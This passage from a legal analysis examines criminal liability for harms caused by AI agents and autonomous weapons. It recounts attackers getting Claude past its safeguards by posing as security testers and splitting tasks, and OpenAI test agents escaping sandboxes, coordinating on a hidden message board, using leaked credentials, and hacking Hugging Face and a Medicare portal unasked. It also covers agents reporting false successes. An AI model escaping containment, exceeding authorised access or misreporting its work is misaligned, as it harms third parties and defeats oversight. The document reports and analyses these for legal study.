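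The argument depends on the premise that a subordinate must have committed a crime, including its mental element. A machine has no mental element, so the superior has no crime to answer for, even if a court is willing to call the machine a subordinate. Coco has the same doubt. He imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon in a city, knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants before. The weapon destroys a school. Coco thinks it unclear whether command responsibility would apply, although the general had the kind of warning that the doctrine is about.

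Commanders can still be liable on this view. Spadaro accepts that the first malfunction may involve no crime, but says it puts both the operator and the superior on notice. If the operator keeps using a weapon he knows is faulty, he may have the mental state required for a crime, and a superior who lets him do so can be liable in the ordinary way. To avoid that, the superior might have to take the weapon out of service until somebody has reprogrammed it.

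### The case for machine subordinates

Buchan and Tsagourias take the opposite view in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020). Their example of an autonomous cyber weapon is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. Its operators couldn't communicate with it once it was inside because the facility's network had no connection to the internet.

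Buchan and Tsagourias define a subordinate as an agent that acts within an organised system of command and control. Like autonomous weapons, soldiers make their own decisions within limits that the system sets. A commander can give a weapon orders, monitor it, change its instructions and replace it. Buchan and Tsagourias treat the weapon's replaceability as evidence of the commander's power, borrowing the idea of fungibility from the cases on control over an organisation. Whether the commander has effective control in a particular case depends on how the weapon works, and control over something like Stuxnet would be doubtful after launch.

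Some writers on autonomous weapons distinguish a weapon that carries out an order in an unexpected way from a "rogue" weapon that pursues a goal outside its orders. On this view, a commander can be responsible for the unexpected method, but not for the rogue weapon. If the same distinction applied to AI agents, a director could be responsible for a good deal of their misconduct. For example, a worker agent that is told to beat a rival's prices and steals a password to do so is still carrying out its order. If it used the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency for some purpose of its own, it would be rogue, and the director would not be responsible as its superior.

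None of this shows that the weapon committed the required crime. According to Spadaro, Buchan and Tsagourias think it is enough that the weapon carried out the prohibited conduct, such as attacking civilians. They reason from cases in which a soldier has an excuse and his superior remains responsible. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has the mental element. More basically, a soldier who shoots a prisoner because someone has threatened to kill him may have an excuse, but he still intends to shoot, as does a ten-year-old who fires a rifle. On the usual view of machines, the weapon intends nothing, so the excuse cases do not show that a superior can be responsible when the subordinate lacks intent.

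Buchan and Tsagourias's better argument is that the superior is guilty of his own failure to act, not of the subordinate's crime. In the Halilović case of 2005, the trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal said that a commander is responsible "not as though he had committed the crime himself", but in proportion to the gravity of what his subordinates did. If the superior's guilt is entirely his own, it matters less that the machine has none. But the judges were talking about crimes committed by people, and the Rome Statute makes superiors responsible for the crimes themselves. The argument therefore supports creating a new offence better than it supports extending the existing doctrine to machines.

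Scharf and Bazzy would still have courts extend command responsibility to AI systems that recommend targets, treating them as "digital subordinates". The commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to ensure that the system is properly designed and tested, and commanders would have to monitor it as they monitor people. Discipline would fall on the humans behind the system, because the system has no intent. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders. Prosecutors could then use the "should have known" standard instead of proving intent, and states wouldn't have to negotiate a new treaty, which few of them currently want to do.

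The proposal depends on treating software as the subordinate and a human as the wrongdoer. Ordinary command responsibility already covers the superior of an analyst or developer who has committed a crime, so the new label adds nothing in that case. If no human has committed a crime, it remains unclear whose crime the superior failed to prevent. Calling developers commanders is also hard to reconcile with the requirement of effective control. Buchan and Tsagourias think programmers within the chain of command would rarely have such control, since they don't decide when to use the weapon or what to attack, although a programmer outside the chain sometimes might.

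As a second route, Scharf and Bazzy would treat the AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who contribute to its attacks as accessories. They rely on the conviction of Germain Katanga, the Congolese militia leader, for contributing to a group's crimes. But Katanga helped human fighters, and the provision he was convicted under refers to a "group of persons". He also knew what the fighters intended, while Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability to people who did not know they were enabling unlawful attacks but should have.

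Whether the weapon counts as a subordinate matters mainly in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the commander knew of a serious risk, the harm was likely but not certain, and no human subordinate committed a crime. Coco's general may well be in that position. A commander who wants civilians to die, or is practically certain that they will, is a perpetrator whatever the weapon's status. One who knowingly lets an operator commit a crime with a weapon is liable as a superior on every view discussed here.

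### A separate offence of failing to supervise

A legislature could deal with that general without treating his weapon as a soldier, by creating the separate offence that Coco mentions, neglect of duty. For AI, the offence might apply to a person in charge of a dangerous system who knows of a serious risk and doesn't take reasonable steps to control it. A wider version would include people who should have known of the risk. The prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anybody else committed a crime.

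A separate offence would answer one of Spadaro's objections. Spadaro warns that extending command responsibility to machines would amount to a negligence standard under which anyone in nominal control was always liable for war crimes, far beyond their actual fault. Under the separate offence, a careless superior would be guilty of carelessness, not of the war crime.

The drawback of a separate supervision offence is its milder label and lower sentence. Under Germany's code of international crimes, a commander who knowingly lets his soldiers commit a war crime faces the same punishment as they do, which can be life imprisonment for killing civilians. One who fails to supervise them properly commits a separate offence with a maximum of five years, or three if he was only negligent. This offence still requires a crime by a subordinate, so it wouldn't apply to Coco's general. Without that requirement,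 a court would convict him of bad supervision and consider the children's deaths only at sentencing, which wouldn't meet Sparrow's demand that somebody answer for each death.

That seems acceptable for a careless general, since the conviction would describe what he did wrong. It would be far too lenient for a general who was practically certain that the weapon would hit another school, but prosecutors might be tempted to use the easier charge against him too. The offence should therefore supplement liability for homicide and war crimes, not replace it.

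The legislature would also have to decide whether the offence requires actual harm. If it does, two equally careless commanders could be treated differently because only one of them happened to cause harm. Without that requirement, the authorities could step in before anybody died, but the offence would need a clear definition of a dangerous system, or it could cover much of the software an army uses.

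The law must also settle who owes the duty. Jenks and Roff, in *AI Enabled Weapons*, think it is impossible for commanders to meet the "should have known" standard with AI-enabled autonomous systems. If an approved weapon's violations were foreseeable, they would hold the officials who reviewed and acquired it criminally liable instead of the commander. "Impossible" is too strong for a commander who has seen the same fault several times. But it is sensible to put part of the duty on the people who approve a system, because they may have months to test it, while a commander in battle may have minutes.

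### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for 13 years, mainly through a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty restricting especially harmful arms. In November 2026 they decided in Geneva to begin drafting international rules. They have not settled whether the rules will be legally binding, and the United States and Russia have opposed binding rules.

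Coco cites the December 2025 version of the experts' draft, along with principles from 2019, for the position that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons and can't transfer accountability to machines. Spadaro notes that, under the 2019 principles, people should also not anthropomorphise the weapons and should keep them within a responsible human chain of command. These positions are closer to Spadaro's view than to the idea of digital subordinates. But a general statement that humans remain responsible doesn't identify which human is responsible or what that person must have known. Even a binding treaty might leave those questions to each country's criminal law.

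### What carries over to a company's agents

Much of the law on command responsibility depends on war. The doctrine covers only international crimes, and its strict "should have known" standard applies only to military commanders. Buchan and Tsagourias limit their argument to that group. Commanders also have a recognised legal duty to prevent their soldiers' crimes, whereas a company manager usually has no general duty to prevent crimes by others. A prosecutor would have to find such a duty in a statute or in the manager's particular role.

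Civilian agents are easier to restrict than autonomous weapons in one respect. An army can't ban its weapons from attacking altogether, so its instructions have to distinguish lawful from unlawful targets, sometimes by weighing expected civilian deaths against military advantage. A logistics company can block its agents from logging in to any outside computer it hasn't approved. A court could therefore say more precisely what a careless manager should have done.

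Hurried approval creates almost the same problem with AI agents. If each of 40 worker agents asks for permission five times an hour, a single employee has 18 seconds for each request. If he approves the use of a stolen password without realising what it is, he probably lacks the knowledge required for the offence of unauthorised access in Britain. His manager would then have no subordinate's crime to answer for, even though she created the conditions for his mistake by giving him 200 requests an hour.

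Spadaro's central premise also applies to civilian cases, because it doesn't depend on war. In version B of the logistics example, the manager ignored records of earlier break-ins, and a worker agent then logged into the rival's server. The agent lacked the mental element of a crime, so the manager would not be liable even under a civilian law modelled on command responsibility, unless that law dropped the requirement that a subordinate commit a crime. She could be liable under a separate offence of failing to supervise the agents, provided that she knew about the earlier break-ins or the offence covered negligence.

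## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude: a director who wants the crime

The manager who ignores her logs is hard to convict because she never wanted a break-in. The hackers behind a 2025 espionage campaign did want one, and leaving most of the work to AI agents makes little difference to their guilt. The law is less certain when the agents go on to commit a further crime or hire people.

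### Four human decisions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts it found and warned affected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

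An orchestrator divided each attack into small technical tasks for worker agents. The agents surveyed the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that they did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations a second.

Humans made the decisions at four points. They chose the targets, approved the move from surveying a system to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords to get further into a network, and decided which data to take and keep. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, or about 1% to 14% of the total time.

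Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so the operators pretended to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Splitting up the work also helped, because each task looked legitimate on its own. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its reports.

Later attackers seem to have needed even less human work. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. International Business Times UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (November 2026) reported an attack in which an AI system stole thousands of logins in under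 six hours.

### Why the operators are perpetrators

The operators meant to get into computers they had no right to enter, and they used software to do it. If courts treat agents as tools, the operators are direct perpetrators, even though they did only a small share of the work. A safe-breaker is likewise responsible for a break-in when a drill cuts through the safe door. The operators also didn't have to choose each step to be liable, so long as the steps served the intrusion they wanted.

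Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, a person commits the basic offence once they make a computer perform any function with the required intent and knowledge, even if they fail to gain access. If British law applied to the campaign, the operators would be guilty of this offence for the targets that kept them out as well as the handful they got into. On a literal reading, a director commits the full offence when she sends the criminal instruction, because sending it makes a computer perform a function, and she would be guilty even if every agent refused.

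Another route is American federal law, which punishes as a principal anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if that person or somebody else did it directly. The provision doesn't require a guilty intermediary, so a prosecutor could use it without settling whether an AI agent is a tool or something closer to a subordinate.

The operators' cover story of security testing would be useful evidence of their state of mind, because genuine testers have the target's permission and the operators knew they had none. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that American prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Each approval would be further evidence, since an operator who read the agents' findings and authorised the next stage can hardly argue that the software acted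 without her.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes an offence of bypassing safeguards, which would cover the operators' lies to Claude. It would add little to the case against them, because they are already guilty of the intrusions. The paper concedes that the offence could also burden researchers who bypass safeguards for harmless reasons.

The agents documented the whole attack as they went. Such records would normally be very useful to a prosecutor, but an agent that reports false successes also records crimes that didn't happen. A court would need to compare the logs with the victim's own systems before accepting that a particular file had been taken. If the logs are wrong, the operator may still be guilty of an attempt, or of the British offence, which doesn't depend on success.

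The operators may have been acting on orders from officials. If so, a court could ask whether those officials controlled an organisation as East Germany's leaders did. The operators would then be the guilty subordinates, and the software would be their equipment.

### Two tests for what the agents add

Agents may do more than their director asked. She is guilty of any additional crime only if she had the mental element it requires, which may be intent or just recklessness.

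Under the other test, German criminal lawyers ask whether the harm realises the danger that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. In their textbook example, a man stabs his enemy, who then dies in a fire at the hospital. The attacker caused the death in the sense that the victim would not otherwise have been there. But a hospital fire isn't the danger that makes stabbing wrongful, so the death isn't attributable to him. English courts reach similar results by asking whether a later event broke the chain of causation.

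Both tests are needed because they can give different results. A director might send agents to copy a hospital's records. If the copying overloads the network and a patient dies because a monitor fails, the death results from one of the dangers of breaking into hospital computers. She still isn't guilty of murder if she neither intended a death nor accepted that one might happen, though she may be guilty of a lesser form of homicide. If the hospital's head of IT instead dies in a car crash on the way to deal with the intrusion, even the lesser charge should fail, because a car crash isn't one of those dangers.

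#### A different kind of crime

A director might order agents to steal a company's files, and the agents might also lock the originals and demand a ransom, though she never thought about blackmail. Under English law, an intention to commit one kind of crime doesn't simply transfer to another. In R v Pembliton (1874), a man threw a stone at people he had been fighting and broke a window instead. The judges quashed his conviction for damaging the window because his intention to hit people did not count as an intention to break the glass.

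She therefore isn't guilty of blackmail, which requires more than carelessness about what the agents might demand. But the Computer Misuse Act also makes it an offence to impair a computer by an unauthorised act, and recklessness is enough for that offence. If she knew that her agents tended to lock files, she is probably guilty of it, even though she never asked them to do so.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes a simpler rule. A user who wants one crime would be liable for a larger crime of the same kind if she foresaw it as possible, but not for an unrelated crime she didn't foresee. The paper takes its foresight test from the 1985 decision that the Supreme Court rejected in Jogee. The test was also designed for defendants who might share in a human companion's crime. A director of AI agents has no such companion, so it seems better to ask whether she herself had the state of mind that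 the added offence requires.

Her later conduct can also make her guilty. In R v Miller (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger, noticed it and done nothing about it. A director who watches her agents lock one server after another, and could stop them, is in much the same position with respect to the damage. If she accepts the ransom knowing where it came from, she commits further offences of her own.

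#### A target nobody chose

GTG-1002's operators picked their targets, but a director could tell agents to break into any company with weak security. Not knowing the victims' names wouldn't excuse her, just as it wouldn't excuse someone who leaves a bomb in a market. The Computer Misuse Act expressly provides that the intent it requires need not be directed at any particular computer or data.

The case is harder if the director names one company and the agents enter another. English law would usually still hold her responsible, because the harm is of the same kind as the harm she intended. In R v Latimer (1886), a man swung his belt at somebody in a pub, hit a woman by mistake and was guilty of wounding her.

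German law has two competing lines of reasoning about unintended victims. When a gunman misses and hits a bystander, German courts generally convict him of an attempt against the intended victim and, at most, a negligent offence against the bystander. But in 1990 the BGH considered the case of a father who had hired a man to kill his son. The man shot a neighbour he mistook for the son, and the court held the father guilty of instigating murder because such a mix-up was within ordinary experience.

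An agent that enters the wrong network is a tool, like the stray bullet, but it selects the victim itself, like the hired killer. The second resemblance seems more important. A gunman aims at one person and misses, whereas the director left the selection to her agents and took the chance that they would get it wrong. If the agents go from a company's network into its IT supplier's, that is a fairly predictable deviation. But if they turn up in an unrelated hospital on another continent, a German court might well find that her intent no longer covers the intrusion.

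#### A director who gives only a goal

A person can be criminally responsible even if the goal he gives an agent is very vague. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes researchers who recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions from a compromised server. In many cases the attacker had given only vague prompts, and Claude had worked out how to find weaknesses and get in. His ignorance of the method is no defence, because he wanted access to other people's computers.

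The difficulty starts with goals that a person could achieve lawfully. "Find out the rival's unpublished prices by Friday" might lead an agent to ring the rival's customers or to steal a password. Suppose a manager has given her agents this goal 100 times and knows that they broke into the rival's computers 98 times. She is practically certain what will happen next, and a jury could find that she intended it. If they broke in 30 times, she is reckless, but recklessness isn't enough for the offence of unauthorised access in Britain.

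The director can still intend a break-in that she considers unlikely. If she tells the orchestrator to try the customers first and steal a password if that fails, her intent is conditional but real. Unlike someone who is merely reckless, she has already decided to have the crime committed if it proves necessary. Nobody can infer that decision from the agents' success rate, so the wording of her instructions would matter a great deal.

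A director who removes every approval step is just as guilty of the crime she wanted, but she leaves much less evidence of what she knew about any other crimes the agents commit. In the 2025 campaign, a prosecutor could examine what the operators saw before each approval. If a director instead types one sentence and returns the next morning, a court has only that sentence and whatever it can infer from her past experience with the agents.

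### Executive Order 14409 and the first prosecutions

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, or to further another crime during such access. It expressly includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information" that somebody then uses for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

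The order creates no new crime. It names three existing statutes on identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and adds all other applicable federal criminal laws. It treats the person who employs agents as the one to prosecute, which fits the view that agents are tools. It doesn't change what a prosecutor must prove about that person's state of mind. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Section 4 has no due date, while the order's other tasks had deadlines of 30 or 60 days.

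Officials have since talked mostly about people who want a crime committed. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) quotes FBI director Kash Patel, who told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue those who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He didn't want to punish people who had built something lawful that a criminal later altered. This approach would protect many developers, but not anyone who intended the crime.

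The Associated Press' *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reports a November 2026 indictment accusing three people of stealing about $129 million by using AI to impersonate company executives and lawyers. If the allegations are true, the defendants used AI in a more familiar way, to pose as other people in a fraud that humans carried out. The case therefore won't settle how far a director is criminally responsible for steps her agents chose. The hacker in Reuters' report would be a better test, if American prosecutors could identify and reach him.

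### When the agents hire people

An AI agent can pay a person to do physical tasks it can't do itself, such as taking a laptop from an office. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise errands for people. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to bring its user a cold Pepsi at the door of a club in Barcelona. The paper also describes a hypothetical case in which a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents hire people for the physical parts. Each hired person might know only about their own errand, much as members of a terrorist cell know little about the other cells.

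In the logistics example, the rival's prices might be on a laptop waiting for repair at the rival's reception desk. The manager tells her agents to steal the laptop, and they hire a courier.

The courier isn't a thief if the AI agents tell her that the laptop belongs to the manager's company and she believes them. The manager is guilty of the theft because she committed it through an innocent agent, the courier. The paper cites the sixteenth-century case of Saunders and Archer, in which John Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know about the poison and passed the apple to their daughter, who died. Saunders was guilty of murdering the child.

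A courier who suspects a crime is harder to judge. She might be offered £300 for ten minutes' work and told to give a false name. Suspicion alone often isn't enough for a conviction, because English law requires a person who helps with a crime to know its essential facts. But courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids asking as if she knew. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* predicts that people who take such jobs will have to be more careful as the risks become better known. That is reasonable for civil liability, but carelessness still wouldn't be enough to make someone guilty of theft.

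If the courier knows the truth, she is a thief and the manager is an accessory. English courts can punish an accessory in the same way as the main offender, so convicting the manager doesn't require proof of exactly what the courier believed. In Germany the manager would be an instigator if the courier knew, and an indirect perpetrator if the agents had deceived her. The manager may not know whether she was deceived, because the agents wrote the messages.

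| What the courier thought | The manager ordered the theft | The manager set only a lawful goal |
|---|---|---|
| She believed the agents' lie | Manager guilty, courier not | Neither guilty |
| She suspected the truth and deliberately didn't ask | Manager guilty, courier probably guilty | Courier probably guilty, manager not |
| She knew the truth | Both guilty | Courier guilty, manager not |

The right-hand column assumes that the manager neither expected the theft nor learned about it in time. The paper's example is a user who asks an agent to "make me lots of money" and discovers weeks later that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme with hired staff. If the staff believed that the business was lawful, nobody had a guilty mind. But if the user keeps the scheme running once he understands what is going on, he is taking part in it on purpose.

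*The AI Criminal Mastermind* counts 20 outcomes across five scenarios and finds somebody clearly liable in only one of the 20. This makes the gap look larger than it is, because the count treats the user, agent, developer and hired person in each scenario as separate outcomes. Five of the 20 therefore concern the agent, which nobody can prosecute. A victim cares whether anyone at all is guilty, and in the table above nobody is guilty in one case out of six.

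The paper also argues that a long chain of agents makes the user's intent and foresight impossible to establish. This is too pessimistic for a user who wanted the crime, because her intent doesn't weaken as her instruction passes through more software. The length of the chain matters more for crimes she didn't ask for, and for finding her. If the user is anonymous, as the paper points out, the courier may be the only person the police can identify, and they may be tempted to pursue only the courier.

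### What the courier changes

Several doctrines that failed for an all-software hierarchy can apply once it includes a person. The manager then acts through another person, which answers Coco's objection that there is none. A courier who knows the truth also commits a crime, which the manager can order, encourage or tolerate.

This matters most if the manager gave a lawful goal and then noticed what the agents had arranged. In Du Cros v Lambourne (1907), an English court held that a car's owner could be guilty of helping his companion drive dangerously, because he sat beside her and could have stopped her. By the same reasoning, a manager who reads the messages to the courier, understands them and lets the job go ahead may be an accessory to theft, provided she meant her inaction to encourage or assist it.

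A common plan is also possible, but not certain, because the manager and the courier may never have communicated directly. If each knows that a willing human is at the other end, the agents are just passing messages between them. But it is hard to see what the two have agreed on if the manager doesn't know the courier exists.

Hired strangers are also replaceable in a way that copies of one model may not be. If nine out of ten people would decline a suspicious errand, each deciding independently, and the agents write to 20 people, the chance that at least one accepts is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). But control over an organisation requires more than replaceable people. The courier is free to ignore the message, she has no place in a chain of command, and the manager's company isn't detached from the law. A court would probably treat the manager as an accessory or instigator. A gang that kept a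 pool of regular couriers and had its agents send them out on crimes every day would be much closer to what Roxin had in mind.

People can also go beyond their instructions. If the courier punches the receptionist, the courier has made her own free decision, and under Jogee the manager is guilty of the assault only if the manager intended to encourage or assist it. Similarly, in Saunders and Archer, Archer had helped Saunders plan to poison his wife, but Saunders watched his daughter eat the poisoned apple and didn't stop her. Archer was not an accessory to the daughter's murder, because he had agreed to a different killing. A manager who told her agents to get the laptop "even if someone has to get hurt" would have a much weaker defence.

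## The 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal: crimes nobody ordered

In mid-2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, and into Australia's Medicare portal, a government website. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted or ordered these intrusions, whereas the hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign wanted their agents to break in. The 2026 cases resemble versions B and C of the logistics example, and whether anyone is guilty would depend mostly on what the people in charge knew beforehand.

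### A test that ended on another company's servers

Hugging Face runs a popular platform for sharing AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the intrusion began while OpenAI was testing internally how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them.

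Agents that got stuck looked for answers elsewhere. They found flaws in a shared service for installing software, then used the service to reach the internet and leave messages for each other. On 10 July one agent collected 14 working Hugging Face credentials that were publicly visible online. Over the next few days, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task but wrongly believed that the test would reject it, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

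These agents divided up the work themselves and sometimes waited for each other's permission. Nobody at OpenAI had organised them into a hierarchy. METR and Redwood Research, which investigated separately, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face (report linked in Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Some agents refused to take part. Another stopped because it thought the attack was unauthorised, then carried on when a different agent posted "GO". Agents in the same situation evidently don't always make the same decision, and a refusal may not last once other agents start giving permission.

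OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The company wanted to measure what the models could do. It had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

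Different people at the company had seen different warnings. In late May one team noticed an agent using the message board, along with several cases of forbidden internet access. On 4 July the agents' activity took down the shared service. The security team blocked one of the agents' routes, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild also erased the message board, which the leaders of the response didn't know existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

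Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert, and disclosed the company's involvement on 21 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It also found that training may have accidentally encouraged the behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one training run in which agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

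### A question about medical spending

The Medicare incident started when OpenAI's research team asked an agent to look into public spending on medicine. Patrick (2026) calls this "a seemingly innocuous query" in *Criminal bots. When AI goes rogue, who goes to jail?* Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament.

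Early on 19 June, Canberra time, the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a government institute. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It then read parts of the internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

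By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had reviewed billions of past runs and recorded the incident. The team took another 29 days to email Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff didn't notice the email for about 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. His deputy, Richard Marles, compared the portal to a not particularly high fence that the agent had climbed without being asked to. Marles also said the information was not very sensitive and had since become public.

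This is very close to version C. A researcher set a lawful goal, and nothing in the published timeline suggests they had any warning.

### Inquiries in two countries

Other companies have had similar incidents. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during testing, a Meta model hacked another company after an error in the test's set-up, and Google made a similar disclosure.

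American states acted first. On 4 August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve every record of the incident (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). In a letter that month, a coalition of states demanded that OpenAI stop such tests until it showed that it could run them responsibly (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). On 24 August, Alabama announced a subpoena for documents. It is investigating possible breaches of its consumer protection laws, not of hacking laws.

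In September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. He called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", especially its failure to act more drastically once researchers knew what the agents were doing. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Hawley sent Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, 16 questions to answer by 1 October. Kapko reports that he also asked Altman who is liable "when AI goes rogue". OpenAI told Kapko that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

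California opened its own investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company, as Duball reported on 2 October in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business a year earlier, had also opened an investigation.

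None of these steps is a criminal charge. By late September the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation, and its director wanted to pursue only people who create rogue models in order to commit crimes, which would rule out both incidents. Attorney General Todd Blanche was less restrictive, saying the Justice Department would investigate "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law". In Australia, Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The government also set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

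### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main American law against hacking. Its offences combine access to a computer with damage to it in several ways, each with its own mental element.

| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access and obtaining information | Intentional | No damage needed |
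| Gaining access and recklessly causing damage | Intentional | Reckless |
| Gaining access and causing damage and financial loss | Intentional | None needed |
| Sending code or commands that cause damage | No access needed | Intentional |

A director who is reckless about whether her agents will break in doesn't commit any of these offences. Recklessness matters only for damage that follows an intentional break-in. "Damage" means impairing data or a system, so copying a file usually doesn't count.

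In 1986 Congress raised the standard for the offence of obtaining information. The 1984 law had applied to people who "knowingly" gained access without authorisation. Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" to exclude people who entered somebody else's files by mistake or through carelessness.

Former prosecutors disagree about how exposed AI companies are to prosecution. Michael Zweiback, who once led a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". He thought that if an escaped agent did substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, pointed to the words "knowingly" and "intentionally" and to the lack of any sign that the companies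 had told their agents to enter another network. He called it "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies had intended the break-ins.

Raj is right about the access offences, at least on what is publicly known: whatever an agent "intends" is hard to attribute to the company, because a program isn't an employee. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that using a leaked credential in this way was "arguably unauthorized". If a human employee had written that and carried on, a prosecutor would have strong evidence of intent and could attribute it to the employer.

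A prosecutor also can't convict one person by combining what several people knew. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew to decide what the bank knew. This might help against OpenAI, where one team had seen the message board and other people decided that testing could continue. It wouldn't help against any of those people individually, because each is responsible only for what he or she knew and did.

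Zweiback's view is more persuasive if somebody gets hurt, because recklessness is enough for some offences against the person. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* discusses two American cases. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and accepted it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. A Californian jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder after one of her two large dogs killed a neighbour. She had ignored repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents, and admitted she wasn't strong enough to hold the dogs. The California Supreme Court held that this kind of murder requires the defendant to be aware that their conduct endangers somebody's life.

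If OpenAI's agents had shut down a hospital and a patient had died, prosecutors would probably ask whether the people in charge were more like Ford's executives or Knoller. The warnings in May and July would count against anyone who knew about them. But those warnings concerned agents misusing OpenAI's own systems, while Knoller's dogs had already bitten a neighbour and attacked other animals.

Comparing AI agents to animals has become popular. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that a tiger's owner is responsible for failing to lock its cage. Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard scholars to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. Dangerous systems with an accountable owner are "pit bulls", and dangerous systems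 without one are "wolves". The Hugging Face agents look more like pit bulls, because OpenAI was running them on its own infrastructure and could stop them once it noticed, although Farrar presents them as a version of the wolf problem.

One of the Harvard scholars, Jordi Weinstock, also warns that no human can easily reconstruct the decisions of thousands of subagents. OpenAI reconstructed these agents' decisions in about five weeks from their messages and written reasoning, but most companies would find that much harder. Even with such a record, a prosecutor would need evidence of what the humans were thinking.

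### Wilful blindness

A person who avoids learning the truth can count as knowing it. In United States v. Jewell (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with marijuana in a secret compartment. He had noticed the compartment but hadn't looked inside. An appeals court upheld his conviction, treating deliberate ignorance as equivalent to knowledge.

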